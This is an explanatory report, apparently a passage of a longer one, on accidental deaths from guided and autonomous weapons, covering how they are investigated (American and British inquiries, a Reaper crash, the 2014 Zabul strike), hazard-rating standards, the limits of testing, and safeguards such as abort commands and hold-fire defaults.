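| January to May 2026 | 25 | 27,000–38,000 | 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 1,500 |

The rate seems to have fallen sharply in 2026. Crews may have become more careful, or Russian officials may have become better at hiding accidents, but it is unclear from the figures which. Astra's figures also can't be compared with the JDAM rate, because they include bombs that fell in empty fields. The British assessment for 2026 lists only one death, at a house in the village of Dubovoye on 16 May. The analysts think accidental drops mostly result from poor arming procedures and mistakes by tired or badly trained aircrew, so the guidance kits may have caused few of them.

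By late September 2026, 474 Israeli soldiers had died in the fighting in Gaza, 82 of them (about 17%) in operational accidents, according to army figures reported by Israel National News. The figures cover accidents of every kind, and the report does not include a count of those involving automated weapons. They also exclude Palestinian civilians. Because the 17% is a share of deaths rather than a rate per use, it would rise if fewer soldiers died in combat, even if accidents were no more frequent.

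### Are automated weapons safer than the alternatives?

There do not appear to be any published figures comparing accidental deaths from guided and unguided weapons used against similar targets. The basic case for guidance is arithmetical. Suppose a crew wants a 90% chance of landing at least one bomb within 10 metres of a target. With a circular error probable of 5 metres, as for a JDAM with a satellite signal, the chance for a single bomb is

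1 − ½^((10/5)²) ≈ 94%

If an unguided bomb had a circular error probable of 100 metres, the chance would be

1 − ½^((10/100)²) ≈ 0.7%

The crew would need about 330 unguided bombs to match one guided bomb, and nearly all would hit something else. A guided bomb would have to be extraordinarily unreliable to endanger as many bystanders. In practice, though, the crew would probably fly lower, use bigger bombs or leave the target alone.

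Lewis (2018), in *AI and Autonomy in War*, lists speed, accuracy and the ability to work around the clock as advantages that machines have over people. The deadliest event in the table supports this argument, because the crew of the *Vincennes* misread accurate data under stress. Lack of sleep may have contributed to the launch in Taiwan. Scharre, who is much more worried about autonomous weapons than Lewis, accepts that automation may well outperform people in normal conditions, just as autopilots have made flying safer.

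Lewis also argues that critics look too narrowly at the weapon. People plan an operation and set limits on it before launching any weapon, and Lewis thinks this makes civilian deaths or fratricide from the commonly feared failures unlikely. The argument is persuasive for a homing torpedo in an area that planners know is empty, but less so for air defence, where such planning failed to protect the Tornado. CNA, the research organisation that published Lewis's paper, also warned that the US military's difficulty in connecting advanced systems increases the risk of both fratricide and civilian deaths, and that autonomous systems could make this worse (CNA, 2017).

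The main argument against automated weapons being safer is that a whole fleet can share a software fault. Scharre calls the worst outcome "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons attack their own side. Nothing in the table is close to this scale. The nearest example is Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 11 days during the invasion of Iraq. Mechanical parts can also share a fault, as the sheared pins in ten South African guns showed.

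Precision can also encourage commanders to attack in places they would otherwise avoid. A commander who would never drop unguided bombs next to a school might approve a single guided one. The safer weapon then adds risk, because the alternative was no attack. It can also make a wrong choice of target deadlier. For example, an inaccurate bomb aimed at the school in Minab would probably have missed it.

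Guided weapons almost certainly kill fewer bystanders than unguided ones when an army has correctly identified a target and would attack it either way. There is no comparable evidence on whether weapons that choose their own targets make fewer mistakes than people would.

### How a safer weapon can kill more people

The expected number of accidental deaths is

uses × failure rate × deaths per failure

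Suppose an army uses an old weapon 10,000 times a year. One use in 1,000 goes wrong and kills two people on average, so about 20 people die each year. A new weapon fails only once in 10,000 uses, but it is cheap and the army uses it a million times a year. If each failure still kills two people, about 200 die each year. The new weapon is ten times safer per use, but it kills ten times as many people because the army uses it 100 times as often.

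Zelensky said in July 2026 that Ukraine was making 10 million drones a year and aimed to reach 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). No public accident rate exists for these drones, so the rates below are assumptions. The calculation also assumes that every drone makes one armed flight and that each fatal accident kills one person.

| Assumed rate of fatal accidents | Deaths a year with 10 million drones | Deaths a year with 20 million drones |
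|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 200 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 20 |

These figures are probably too high for any given rate, because some drones carry no explosives and others never leave the warehouse. Restricting the calculation to small first-person-view drones would not change it much. UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) reports that Yegor Firsov, a Ukrainian soldier and former member of parliament, put planned production of these drones at 8 to 9 million for 2026. The same article says Ukraine makes even more bomber and interceptor drones, which is hard to reconcile with Zelensky's total of 10 million.

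Even very good engineering would leave some accidents at this volume. The American fuze standard allows one safety failure in a million before arming. At that rate, 10 million drones would have about ten failures a year, though not every failure would kill someone.

Growing use of drones makes it harder to reduce the total number of accidental deaths. Drone deliveries to Ukraine's defence ministry so far in 2026 were almost 3.7 times those in the same period of 2025, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026). If use grew by the same factor, the accident rate would have to fall by about 73% to keep the number of deaths steady.

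The drones could cause more accidental deaths and still be worth using. Ukraine's defence minister, Yevhen Khmara, argues that they reduce the risks to soldiers. If they spare thousands of soldiers from dangerous assaults, they could prevent far more deaths than they cause among their crews, even if accidents killed 100 crew members a year. The argument is weaker for civilians living under the flight paths, who may face new risks without gaining the same protection.

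## How are these deaths investigated?

Armed forces investigate most of these deaths themselves, and many hold two separate inquiries into the same accident. Safety investigators try to find the cause quickly so that the force can prevent a repeat, and they protect what witnesses tell them. An accident or command investigation produces a record that the force can publish or use to settle claims and discipline people.

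It is hard for one inquiry to both prevent further accidents and give the families of the dead an explanation. A technician who forgot to fit a pin is more likely to admit it if the admission cannot lead to punishment, and the force needs to know within days if other weapons lack the same pin. But the families cannot read a confidential report.

### The American boards

A US Air Force safety board meets within days of a serious accident and has about 30 days to report, according to Air Combat Command's *Air Force Safety and Mishap Investigations* (2025). It spends the first week or so collecting facts and interviewing witnesses, and the next two weeks on findings and recommendations. It works fast partly because it does not have to meet a heavy burden of proof.

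The board's report has a factual part and a privileged part. The privileged part contains the confidential testimony and the board's reasoning, and only people who need it to prevent accidents may see it. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021) bars commanders from using it to punish or reprimand anyone, or to decide who is liable for damage. The board's president can offer confidentiality to a witness who seems reluctant to talk, but it is not automatic, and a witness who then lies loses the protection.

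Air Force boards may offer witnesses confidentiality after accidents with aircraft or guided missiles and after friendly fire, but normally not after accidents with explosives. The Air Force's safety chief can approve exceptions for complex or specifically military equipment. An armed drone is both an aircraft and an explosive device. If an American crew died as the two Israelis in Gaza did, whether their comrades could speak in confidence might depend on how the Air Force classified the accident.

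An accident board starts work after the safety board has handed over the factual part of its report and released its witnesses. The U.S. Air Force's *Aerospace and Ground Accident Investigations* (2019) bars members of the accident board from seeing the safety board's privileged material, and most who do see it have to leave. The accident board interviews witnesses itself, writes a public report and briefs the families. Its president names a cause only if the evidence makes it more likely than not, and is solely responsible for the text. A commander must approve the report, but approval means only that it meets the rules. Federal law prevents anyone from using the board president's opinion on the cause as evidence in a lawsuit or prosecution over the accident.

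The Air Force grades mishaps from Class A to Class E. Class A means a death, a permanent total disability, a destroyed aircraft or at least $2.5 million of damage. Classes B, C and D start at $600,000, $60,000 and $25,000 of damage, and a permanent partial disability also counts as Class B. Class E covers anything below that. The classes help to track trends. Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours generally rose across the Pentagon from 2020 to 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents*. But because the classes reflect only actual harm, a stray bomb that lands in an empty field beside a school could be placed in the lowest class.

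Some drone losses need no mishap report. If a commander knowingly sends a drone into conditions where it may well be lost, and it is lost, the safety office only has to email a short account to the Air Force's safety chief. This is sensible for expendable drones in combat, but it means a fault could destroy several drones before anyone examines it properly.

### The Army's 15-6 and its limits

The Air Force does not require an accident board for enemy action or suspected friendly fire, so incidents like the 2003 Patriot shootdowns would not automatically get one. The combatant commander, who is usually in charge of all US forces in a region, is responsible for investigating friendly fire. If an Army officer investigating apparent enemy fire finds signs of friendly fire, the officer must stop at once so that the combatant commander can open a new inquiry.

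The Army's usual inquiry is called a 15-6, after the number of its governing regulation, the U.S. Army's *Procedures for Administrative Investigations and Boards of Officers* (2016). A commander appoints an investigating officer with a memorandum that sets the purpose, the scope and the kind of findings required. The officer should also examine relevant wider matters, such as training and leadership. A commander whose own policies are in question should pass the case to a superior. Unlike the president of an Air Force accident board, the investigating officer does not make the final findings, because the approving commander can change them if the evidence allows it. The Army can use the evidence against individuals. The U.S. Army's *Army Directive 2025-07 (Standardization of Investigation and Personnel Action Processes)* (2025) updated how the Army processes these cases.

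Whether an inquiry finds fault can depend on its remit. On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. The attack was deliberate, so the deaths were not accidental, but the Army's 15-6 report illustrates a narrow remit. ABC News, which reviewed a heavily redacted copy, reported that the document neither assigned blame nor recommended discipline. Yet one soldier interviewed for it called the port "a soft target", and another said that the regional command did not consider counter-drone defences there a priority.

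The US Army's investigation into the drone strike that killed six soldiers in Kuwait did not blame anyone. According to an official cited in the Associated Press' *US Army probe finds Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait*, the investigators had concentrated on the facts and circumstances, and looking for wrongdoing would have required a different approach. The lack of blame is therefore weak evidence that nobody was at fault. The investigation's report also stated that "every effort was made" to prevent casualties, although the inquiry was not set up to judge people's conduct.

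### The British service inquiry

Britain puts its main safety inquiries outside the chain of command. The Defence Safety Authority, an independent regulator within the defence ministry, keeps investigators ready to travel anywhere in the world. They investigate without assigning blame, according to the authority's *DSA 01.4 Investigations*. They first write a short report on what happened and whether there is anything to learn from it. The authority's director general then decides whether to hold a statutory service inquiry or a simpler non-statutory inquiry.

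A service inquiry usually has a panel of three, led by a lieutenant colonel or an officer of equal rank. It produces initial findings within four to six weeks and a full report in about a year. The family gets a redacted copy, and the ministry usually publishes one online. If there is an inquest, the coroner (the official who investigates the death) gets the unredacted report. A non-statutory inquiry may consist of one person and cannot compel civilians to testify, and the ministry does not normally publish its report online.

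The published British report can include recommendations, so outsiders can ask whether the ministry did what the panel advised. The US Air Force keeps its safety board's recommendations in the privileged part of the report. British units must also notify investigators of near misses in which someone could easily have died, even if nothing was damaged. The RAF's inquiry into the Tornado, which criticised both the Patriot battery and British planning, took place under an older system.

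### A Reaper in the Mediterranean

An accident that hurt nobody gives a clear view of how an American accident board reasons. On 16 December 2024, an MQ-9A Reaper, a large drone that can carry weapons, was flying over the Mediterranean with a crew controlling it from Missouri. The U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2025) describes the flight's last minutes to the second, because the drone sent back data almost until it hit the water. The times are in GMT:

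- 17:00:18: The engine's torque (its turning force) fell from normal to nothing within a second.
- 17:00:46: The pilot called for full power, with no effect.
- 17:16:00: A sensor detected metal in the engine oil.
- 17:18:16: The crew shut the engine down.
- 17:23:02: The data stopped, with the drone close to the sea.

In between, the crew worked through emergency checklists and swapped workstations in case the fault was in the control station. They then steered the drone towards an empty stretch of water.

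The Air Force appointed a board of five in March 2025: a colonel, a lawyer, a Reaper pilot, a maintenance specialist and a recorder. They checked the crew's training, rest and drug tests, the weather and the maintenance records, and found that none of these had contributed. General Atomics, the drone's maker, analysed the data. After the failure, the two onboard computers that report engine speed gave different figures. Both were accurate, which can happen only if the propeller has disconnected from the engine.

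It was harder to say which part had broken. General Atomics suspected a ring in the gearbox that holds a coupling in place. As the ring wears, the coupling can slide backwards until only a small part of its teeth engage, and the teeth eventually fail. Such rings had worn out on other Reapers, and mechanics were already replacing them twice as often as originally planned, according to Task & Purpose's *Details in an Air Force crash report open window on drone flights* (2025). But this ring was only about halfway to its next replacement, which is early for one to fail.

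General Atomics also considered a bearing failure but ruled it out, because earlier bearing failures had come from one suspect batch and had given warning signs in the oil system. Four other parts could have produced the same data, but the company thought them unlikely causes because they had no history of failing.

The board concluded that the coupling assembly had failed, but it did not accept the ring as the proven cause because nobody had recovered the wreck. It was right to be cautious about the ring, and it could have been more cautious about the coupling assembly, since the only evidence that the four other parts had not failed was their good record. General Atomics was also analysing its own drone, and it favoured an explanation that placed the fault in an engine made by another company, Honeywell. The speed readings leave little doubt that the propeller came loose, but investigators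 would have needed the gearbox to confirm the rest.

Other Reaper crashes show how much investigators rely on wreckage. After one in November 2023, the manufacturer's tests narrowed the fault to two possibilities inside the fuel control unit, but the U.S. Air Force could not tell which was right without the parts. In another 2023 case, the drone sank before anyone could inspect its engine, and the Air Force could not determine the specific cause. When a Reaper came down on land in August 2025, a team recovered its sensitive equipment before the rest was destroyed. The Air Force traced that crash to a chafed wire inside the fuel control unit.

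### The 2014 strike in Zabul

On 9 June 2014, during a firefight with the Taliban in Zabul province, Afghanistan, an American B-1B bomber dropped two guided 500-pound bombs on a ridge, killing five American soldiers and one Afghan soldier. The bombs went where the crew had aimed them, so the deaths belong with the wrong-input cases and would add six to the wider count of about 670.

The Americans were using infrared strobes to show aircraft where they were. An Air Force controller on the ground asked the bomber's crew whether they could see any strobes, and they said no. Their targeting pod, a camera system mounted on the aircraft, could not have shown any because it detects heat, not the much shorter wavelengths of near-infrared light that the strobes emit. The crew's night-vision goggles could detect strobes, but only within about 7 kilometres. Not seeing a strobe was therefore poor evidence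 of an enemy, as a missing IFF reply is. The crew located their target by its muzzle flashes, which came from the Americans' own guns.

The controller also told the crew that the nearest friendly troops were 300 metres away, twice the true distance. Faulty radios made it harder for the men on the ridge to correct this.

Major General Jeffrey Harrigian investigated for eight weeks and concluded that the deaths were avoidable. He faulted the American ground commander for poor supervision and the controller for giving a wrong position and not following procedures. The bomber's crew had relied too much on the pod and had not questioned distances that kept changing. The inquiry also identified the pod's blind spot, which none of the American troops on the ground had known about.

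Most of the consequences fell on individuals. The controller had to leave special operations. The ground commander fought the findings with lawyers' help and won, but his military career was over. The Air Force retrained B-1B crews and told them about the pod's blind spot, but had no plans to fix it. The father of one of the dead soldiers argued that the other mistakes didn't matter compared with the blind spot. He was probably right that the attack would have stopped if the strobes had been visible. But even with the same pod, a crew and a controller who knew its limits would not have relied on it to find strobes. People senior to those Harrigian mainly blamed should have told them about those limits.

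### Why automated weapons are harder to investigate

The Reaper's investigators had plenty of data but no wreck. A loitering munition that destroys itself may leave investigators with neither.

If logs survive, the maker may be the only organisation that can read them, and it has an interest in what the investigation finds. American safety boards can promise confidentiality to contractors who designed or built the equipment. This gives the contractors' engineers a reason to be frank, but it can also keep their analysis from the accident board, the families and the public.

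Enemy interference is difficult to exclude because jamming leaves no physical trace at the crater. A jammer weakens the signals from every satellite at once, but a broken aerial does too, so investigators also need records from other receivers nearby. If those receivers worked normally, jamming is less likely. Spoofing can be harder to detect because the receiver may log strong signals and a plausible position. A sudden difference between the positions given by satellite and inertial navigation would be a clue.

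Investigators also have trouble explaining errors made by learned software. Suppose a drone attacks a combine harvester that its program has labelled a tank, and investigators have both the picture and an exact copy of the program. They can run the program again and get the same label, but they still won't know why it chose that label, because there is no written rule to read.

The investigators could cover parts of the picture one at a time. If the score falls sharply when they cover the harvester's long pipe, the program may have mistaken the pipe for a gun. But the program may instead be reacting to the grey square covering the pipe, which makes the picture unlike the training pictures. Other methods highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues found that some of these methods gave similar highlights even after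 they replaced learned numbers in a program with random ones.

Investigators may not need a full explanation of the mistake to prevent a repeat. They could show the program 1,000 pictures of harvesters. If it classified 300 of them as tanks, the army would know not to use it over farmland at harvest time. An explanation matters more for deciding whether the developers should have foreseen the mistake.

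### What weapons would need to record

Several disputes about past accidents continue because nobody kept, or nobody has released, a fairly simple record.

| Record | Dispute it could help to settle |
|---|---|
| Coordinates at each step from controller to bomb | Whether the controller near Kandahar read out the wrong position or the receiver sent it |
| The weapon's mode and every command, with times | Whether a person ordered the launch at the Tornado |
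| What the operator's screen showed | Whether the *Vincennes* crew looked up a reused label |
| Strength of radio and satellite signals | Whether jamming played any part in the Gaza crash |
| State of the fuze | Whether the Gaza drone was still armed when the men lifted it |
| Last images, the program's scores and its exact version | Whether software chose the target in Zaporizhzhia |

Apart from the images, this takes little space. If a munition saved 200 bytes of readings ten times a second, a 30-minute flight would produce

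200 × 10 × 1,800 = 3.6 million bytes

which is about the size of one photo from a phone. Getting the data out is the hard part. A compressed image of 50,000 bytes would take four seconds to send over a link that carries 100,000 bits a second. But jamming may cut the link, and a transmission can also give away the drone's position. A memory chip that could survive the warhead would be heavy and expensive for a small drone.

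A cheaper first step would be for the control station to save everything up to launch, including the software version, the settings and the orders. These records would show what people had told the weapon to do, but not the final choice of target. Records can also help an enemy who captures them. Ukrainian officials, for example, read the code on an unencrypted computer from a Russian drone. Encryption would reduce that risk.

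### Should outsiders investigate?

A force that investigates itself may be reluctant to find fault with its commanders or its equipment. Stephen Ramsbottom, an Army major wounded at Port Shuaiba, told the Associated Press that the military "investigating itself just isn't really working" and asked for an outside inquiry. The Army's rule on conflicts of interest helps only a little, because the superior who takes over the case is also in the Army. Governments also control when findings are published, as the delay over Minab shows. After the Siberia Airlines crash, by contrast, a body outside both armed forces contradicted two governments' initial statements.

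Armed forces have reasonable objections to investigations by outsiders. Outsiders would learn a weapon's weaknesses, might be unable to reach a battlefield and would rarely know the equipment well. A force also needs to know within days whether its other weapons are safe to use. The U.S. Air Force (2019) says, in a pamphlet on accidents involving both military and civil aircraft, that agencies treat witnesses, analysis and publication too differently for a joint investigation with shared responsibility to be practical.

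That is a good reason not to share one investigation, but outsiders could still run a separate one. Investigators can hold security clearances, and speed matters mainly in the safety investigation. An independent body could take over the second inquiry, which has to wait for the safety board anyway. Britain has partly done this, with a director general who is outside the chain of command but inside the ministry.

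### The offices that tracked civilian harm

Foreign civilians have little power to make an army investigate their relatives' deaths. In 2022, after news reports about botched American air strikes in Afghanistan and Syria, the Pentagon adopted a plan of more than 100 measures on civilian harm. According to Just Security, the plan called for a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and for staff at the regional commands to assess cases.

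The Trump administration began dismantling this system in 2025. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that officials had orders to plan the center's closure, although formally closing it requires approval from Congress. The center's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to a report shared with The Intercept (2026). The report also says the Pentagon scrapped a database of civilian-harm records and was developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. The assistant might help the remaining staff assess more cases, but it cannot make up for missing records.

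In a letter, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote that civilian-harm staff at the regional commands had been cut by more than 90%. Officials described a similar cut at Central Command.

Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett (2026), in *From Promise to Peril*, argue that the reversal has contributed to more civilian casualties and left victims without redress. Its effect on casualties is hard to measure because the war with Iran would probably have raised civilian deaths even with a full staff. The reversal affects investigations more directly, since far fewer people are left to assess reports of harm.

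Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made the cuts against the advice of senior officers, and the backlash may lead to a partial restoration, according to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026). Lawmakers including Crow and Warren have written to Hegseth about the cuts, citing a May 2026 evaluation by the Pentagon's inspector general. If the staff return, they may have to rebuild the database before they can look for patterns across cases.

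## What can prevent these accidents before and during use?

American weapons programmes have to look for hazards while engineers are still designing the weapon. Using a method called system safety, they list what could go wrong, rate each hazard by severity and likelihood, and reduce the worst ones before anyone uses the weapon. The rules are in a military standard, MIL-STD-882. The current edition is version E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), and GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) lists its latest change as dated 27 September 2023. In 2024 a working group identified 62 gaps in the standard, according to slides presented to the NDIA, an American defence industry association. The Air Force planned to write a version F if the group recommended one, but none appears to have come out yet.

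### Rating a hazard

Severity has four levels. The highest, "Catastrophic", covers anything that could kill someone or cause at least $10 million of damage, so a drone that might kill its pilot gets the same rating as a missile that might destroy an airliner. Likelihood has five levels, plus a sixth for hazards that engineers have removed altogether. Severity and likelihood together give the risk level:

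| Likelihood | Chance over one item's life | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
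| Improbable | Under 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The chances in the second column are examples from an appendix, and a programme can set its own.

Before the weapon exposes anyone to a known hazard, an official must accept the remaining risk. Under Pentagon purchasing rules, the programme manager can accept a Low or Medium risk, but only a more senior programme executive can accept a Serious one, and only the service's top acquisition official can accept a High one. A representative of the weapon's future users must also agree to Serious and High risks.

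The standard defines an acceptable risk as one that the responsible official is willing to accept. This definition is circular, and the standard, like Directive 3000.09, sets no numerical limit. But an official has to sign to accept the risk from each hazard, and sign again if accidents or complaints show that the risk is higher than expected. An official who had to sign for Patriot's known tendency to misclassify aircraft might have demanded a fix, or at least a warning to the crews.

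### An armed drone that flies home

Suppose a small explosive drone flies back to its launch point whenever it loses its radio link. It could kill its crew, so the severity is Catastrophic. To estimate the likelihood, engineers can multiply the chances of each step. Assume that the drone loses its link on one flight in 20, that the fuze is still armed on one in five of those returns, and that one in 50 of the armed drones explodes among the crew, either on landing or when somebody picks it up. The chance per flight is

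1/20 × 1/5 × 1/50 = 1/5,000

The drone normally flies only once, so this is also the chance over its life. That makes the likelihood Remote and the risk Serious.

This rating could easily be wrong. If an enemy's jamming breaks the link on half of all flights instead of one in 20, the chance rises to 1 in 500, which is Occasional, and the risk becomes High. The number of drones matters too, because the standard also describes each likelihood level for a whole fleet. Even at the original failure rate, an army that flies 100,000 of these drones a year should expect about 20 such explosions, which fits the fleet description of Probable, "Will occur frequently", and again makes the risk High. The mandatory part of the standard does not specify which description to use when they disagree. A programme that rates one drone at a time could therefore get a lower rating than one that considers the whole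 fleet.

The standard ranks the possible fixes from most to least effective. For this drone they might be:

- Remove the hazard: the drone never flies back with a warhead, and lands or cuts its motors instead.
- Change the design to reduce the risk: the drone returns to an empty field several hundred metres from the crew.
- Add a safety device: a mechanism makes the fuze safe again before the drone turns round.
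- Add a warning: a light shows that the warhead is armed.
- Rely on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment: crews learn to stay away from a fallen drone.

Engineers still have to check each fix for new hazards, since a drone that cuts its motors may fall on someone else. A fix that reduced the risk tenfold, to 1 in 50,000, would not change the rating, because the Remote level covers a thousandfold range of probabilities. Even a chance below one in a million would leave the risk at Medium.

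The Israeli army's instruction not to touch a fallen Atalef belongs at the bottom of this list. The American standard advises against relying on procedures and training alone when a hazard could kill. Israel does not have to follow the standard, but the deaths in Gaza illustrate the reason for the advice. A procedure protects only people who know it and follow it under pressure.

Any such list also contains only the hazards someone has thought of. To prevent the strike near Kandahar this way, an engineer would have had to imagine a controller changing the receiver's batteries while calling in a bomb.

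### Software that acts alone

The standard treats software differently from hardware because engineers have no good way to estimate how often a particular software function will fail. They can measure how quickly steel pins wear out, but a programming error is present from the first day and does no harm until certain conditions trigger it. Engineers following the standard therefore assess software by how bad the result of a failure could be and how much control the software has.

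Software has the most control if it can cause a mishap before a person or a separate safety device can intervene. It has less if an independent safeguard has time to act, and less still if a person must complete each command. When a death is possible, the first two cases require the strictest checks. Engineers must analyse the requirements, overall structure, detailed design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Engineers may leave out the code analysis if a person must complete each command and there are independent backups.

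The safety standard calls its top category "autonomous", but Directive 3000.09 defines the word differently. A Patriot in supervised mode is autonomous under the directive even though an operator can stop it. Under the standard, its category depends on whether the operator has enough time to do so. When a Patriot shot down the F/A-18 in 2003, the launcher fired as soon as it was ready, which left the operator very little time to stop it.

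A programme can skip the strictest work, but it must then record the software's contribution as a High risk. The manager decides whether to pay for the work or ask for formal acceptance of the risk. The rule still allows a programme to field poorly checked software, but it should stop anyone from doing so unknowingly.

Code analysis is much less useful for a learned recogniser because it has no written rule for engineers to check, so they have to rely more on testing.

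### What testing can show

A weapon can pass every test and still be fairly dangerous. If it fails with probability *p* on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians often set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on a weapon's failure rate is still about 1 in 100. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one failure occurs. Showing that it is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure.

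Even if all 450 or so JDAMs in the original tests had worked, the upper bound on their failure rate would have been about 1 in 150. Firing 30,000 Patriot interceptors, at roughly $4 million each, would cost about $120 billion. Testing the same number of $500 drones would cost $15 million, which a large programme could afford.

Engineers can run millions of trials in a simulator, but those trials test only the conditions someone has built into it. A simulator that left out interference between nearby radars would never have produced the false track that led to the F/A-18's loss.

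Real trials can be just as narrow. Patriot's clock error grew the longer the system ran, and it caused the system to lose track of a Scud only after about 20 hours. Testers could have repeated an eight-hour trial 30,000 times without losing track once. The 3/n rule would then have given an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of failure per trial, yet the battery at Dhahran, which had run for 100 hours, was certain to look in the wrong place.

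The same problem arises when an army moves a weapon somewhere new. Suppose a recogniser wrongly attacks one harmless vehicle in 100,000 in the desert and one in 100 in snow. In 30,000 desert trials it would probably make no mistakes. An army that trusted the resulting upper bound, about one in 10,000, would underestimate the error rate in snow a hundredfold.

Software updates also weaken test results, because the earlier trials tested a different program. Even an update to one part can affect others, as when the incomplete correction to Patriot's clock affected calculations elsewhere in the software. If an army updated a drone every two weeks and wanted to re-establish a bound of 1 in 10,000 each time, it would need more than 2,000 failure-free trials a day. In practice, engineers rerun a fixed set of old tests after each change, which can show that familiar problems have not returned but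 provides little evidence about new ones.

AI tools that write code will probably make updates more frequent. Pentagon rules that took effect on 8 September 2026 treat AI-generated code as unverified and require a person to approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Development teams must also record which models and versions they used, which should help investigators. But approval could become a formality if reviewers receive more changes than they can read.

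### Limiting where a weapon can go and what it can hit

Because testing cannot find every fault, armed forces also limit the harm that a fault can do. A weapon with an area limit repeatedly compares its position with a stored boundary and ends the attack if it crosses that boundary. Weapons can also have a time limit, which ends the attack after a set period.

A range limit could have saved Siberia Airlines Flight 1812, if the S-200 missile overshot its target as American officials believed. The limit would have had to work independently of the missile's self-destruct, which reportedly failed. The missile crew might also have stopped the missile by switching off its guiding radar beam after the target drone was destroyed.

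Commanders can also keep people out of a weapon's reach. The area they clear should depend on how far the weapon can fly if it misses. For the S-200, that area included an airline route. If the official Iranian account is correct, a fixed safety distance would have kept the *Konarak* away from the practice target. Iran could have prevented the loss of Flight 752 by closing its airspace after firing missiles at American forces.

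Limits on target type work only if the weapon can measure something that separates the intended target from everything else. A ballistic missile flies several times faster than a jet, so a final speed check by the interceptor might have saved Nathan White's F/A-18. The Tornado was harder to distinguish from an anti-radiation missile, but a rule limited to the types Iraq was known to have might have excluded it. A minimum target size for anti-ship missiles could have protected the fishing boat off Penghu, but this limit is less useful because it would also protect small warships.

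An abort command lets someone stop a weapon after launch. It could have saved the fisherman in 2016, because the missile flew for about two minutes and the crew would almost certainly have noticed the launch. An abort is less useful when the crew still believes the target is hostile, as the Patriot crew did when it fired at the Tornado. Designers also have to protect the radio link so that an enemy can't jam the command or send a false one. If the missile destroys itself over a town, its debris still falls there.

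### Checks before firing

In a coordinate read-back, the aircrew reads the target's position from the weapon's computer, and the person who supplied it compares it with the original. This would probably have caught the swapped figures in Kabul if the mistake happened after someone had written down the correct position. Software could also add a check digit, like the one on a bank card. The check digit depends on all the other digits and their order, so it no longer matches them after most typing errors and swaps.

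In the bombing near Kandahar, the aircraft's computer could have compared the aim point with the reported positions of friendly troops and blocked the bomb's release if they were too close. A read-back would not have prevented the bombing, because the controller sent the position on his screen and the crew would have read the same numbers back to him. The computer check depends on accurate positions, so it would have helped in Zabul in 2014 only if the computer had received the soldiers' positions directly instead of relying on the controller.

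Neither check helps if planners have chosen the wrong building. The simplest safeguard for Minab would have been a rule that someone must look at a recent image of each target before it is approved.

Crews have to check IFF in the air as well as on the ground, because a transponder can fail after take-off, as the Tornado's probably did. If the crew had asked a friendly radar operator to query the aircraft before they flew home, they would probably have learned that the transponder wasn't replying and could have followed the procedure for a broken IFF.

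A weapon that holds fire by default fires only when it receives a clear order to do so. With this setting, the order to bring launchers to "ready" in April 2003 would only have prepared them, and White would probably have survived. In Taiwan, the console could have blocked the launch of a live missile at a simulated target. The Tor crew near Tehran already needed permission from the command centre, but the operator could fire without it and did. A launcher that required an electronic code from the command centre would have enforced the rule.

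If a battery needs permission to fire, an enemy can disarm it by cutting its communications, and permission may come too late to stop a ballistic missile. One compromise is to hold fire by default against anything that could be an aircraft, and allow automatic fire only at objects moving too fast and descending too steeply to be aircraft. This would have protected the Tornado but not the F/A-18, because Patriot reported a ballistic missile in that case.

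Training can prevent accidents that come from misunderstanding a machine. The bomber crew over Zabul might have held its fire if it had known about the targeting pod's blind spot, and Patriot crews might have waited if their drills had included false alarms. The safety standard ranks training last because people forget and get tired. But trained people can sometimes catch a hazard that no engineer listed, as Stanislav Petrov did when he doubted a warning of five American missiles.

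### Who has to approve an autonomous weapon

The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons against an enemy that adapts and uses countermeasures. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get operator input before continuing. Trained operators must be able to understand the weapon's controls and see its status. After a software change, engineers must repeat tests to check that the safety features still work.

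Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research joins them before development, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them before fielding. Their review covers safety, testing plans and human judgement, and there is a separate legal review. In urgent cases the deputy secretary can waive the senior review, but not the legal one.

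Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 version added a flowchart and a working group to guide programmes through the process, but no major new limits. The senior review applies only to autonomous weapons that are not exempt, according to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates Autonomy in Weapons System directive*. The exemptions are wide, covering all semi-autonomous weapons and any supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks without selecting people as targets.

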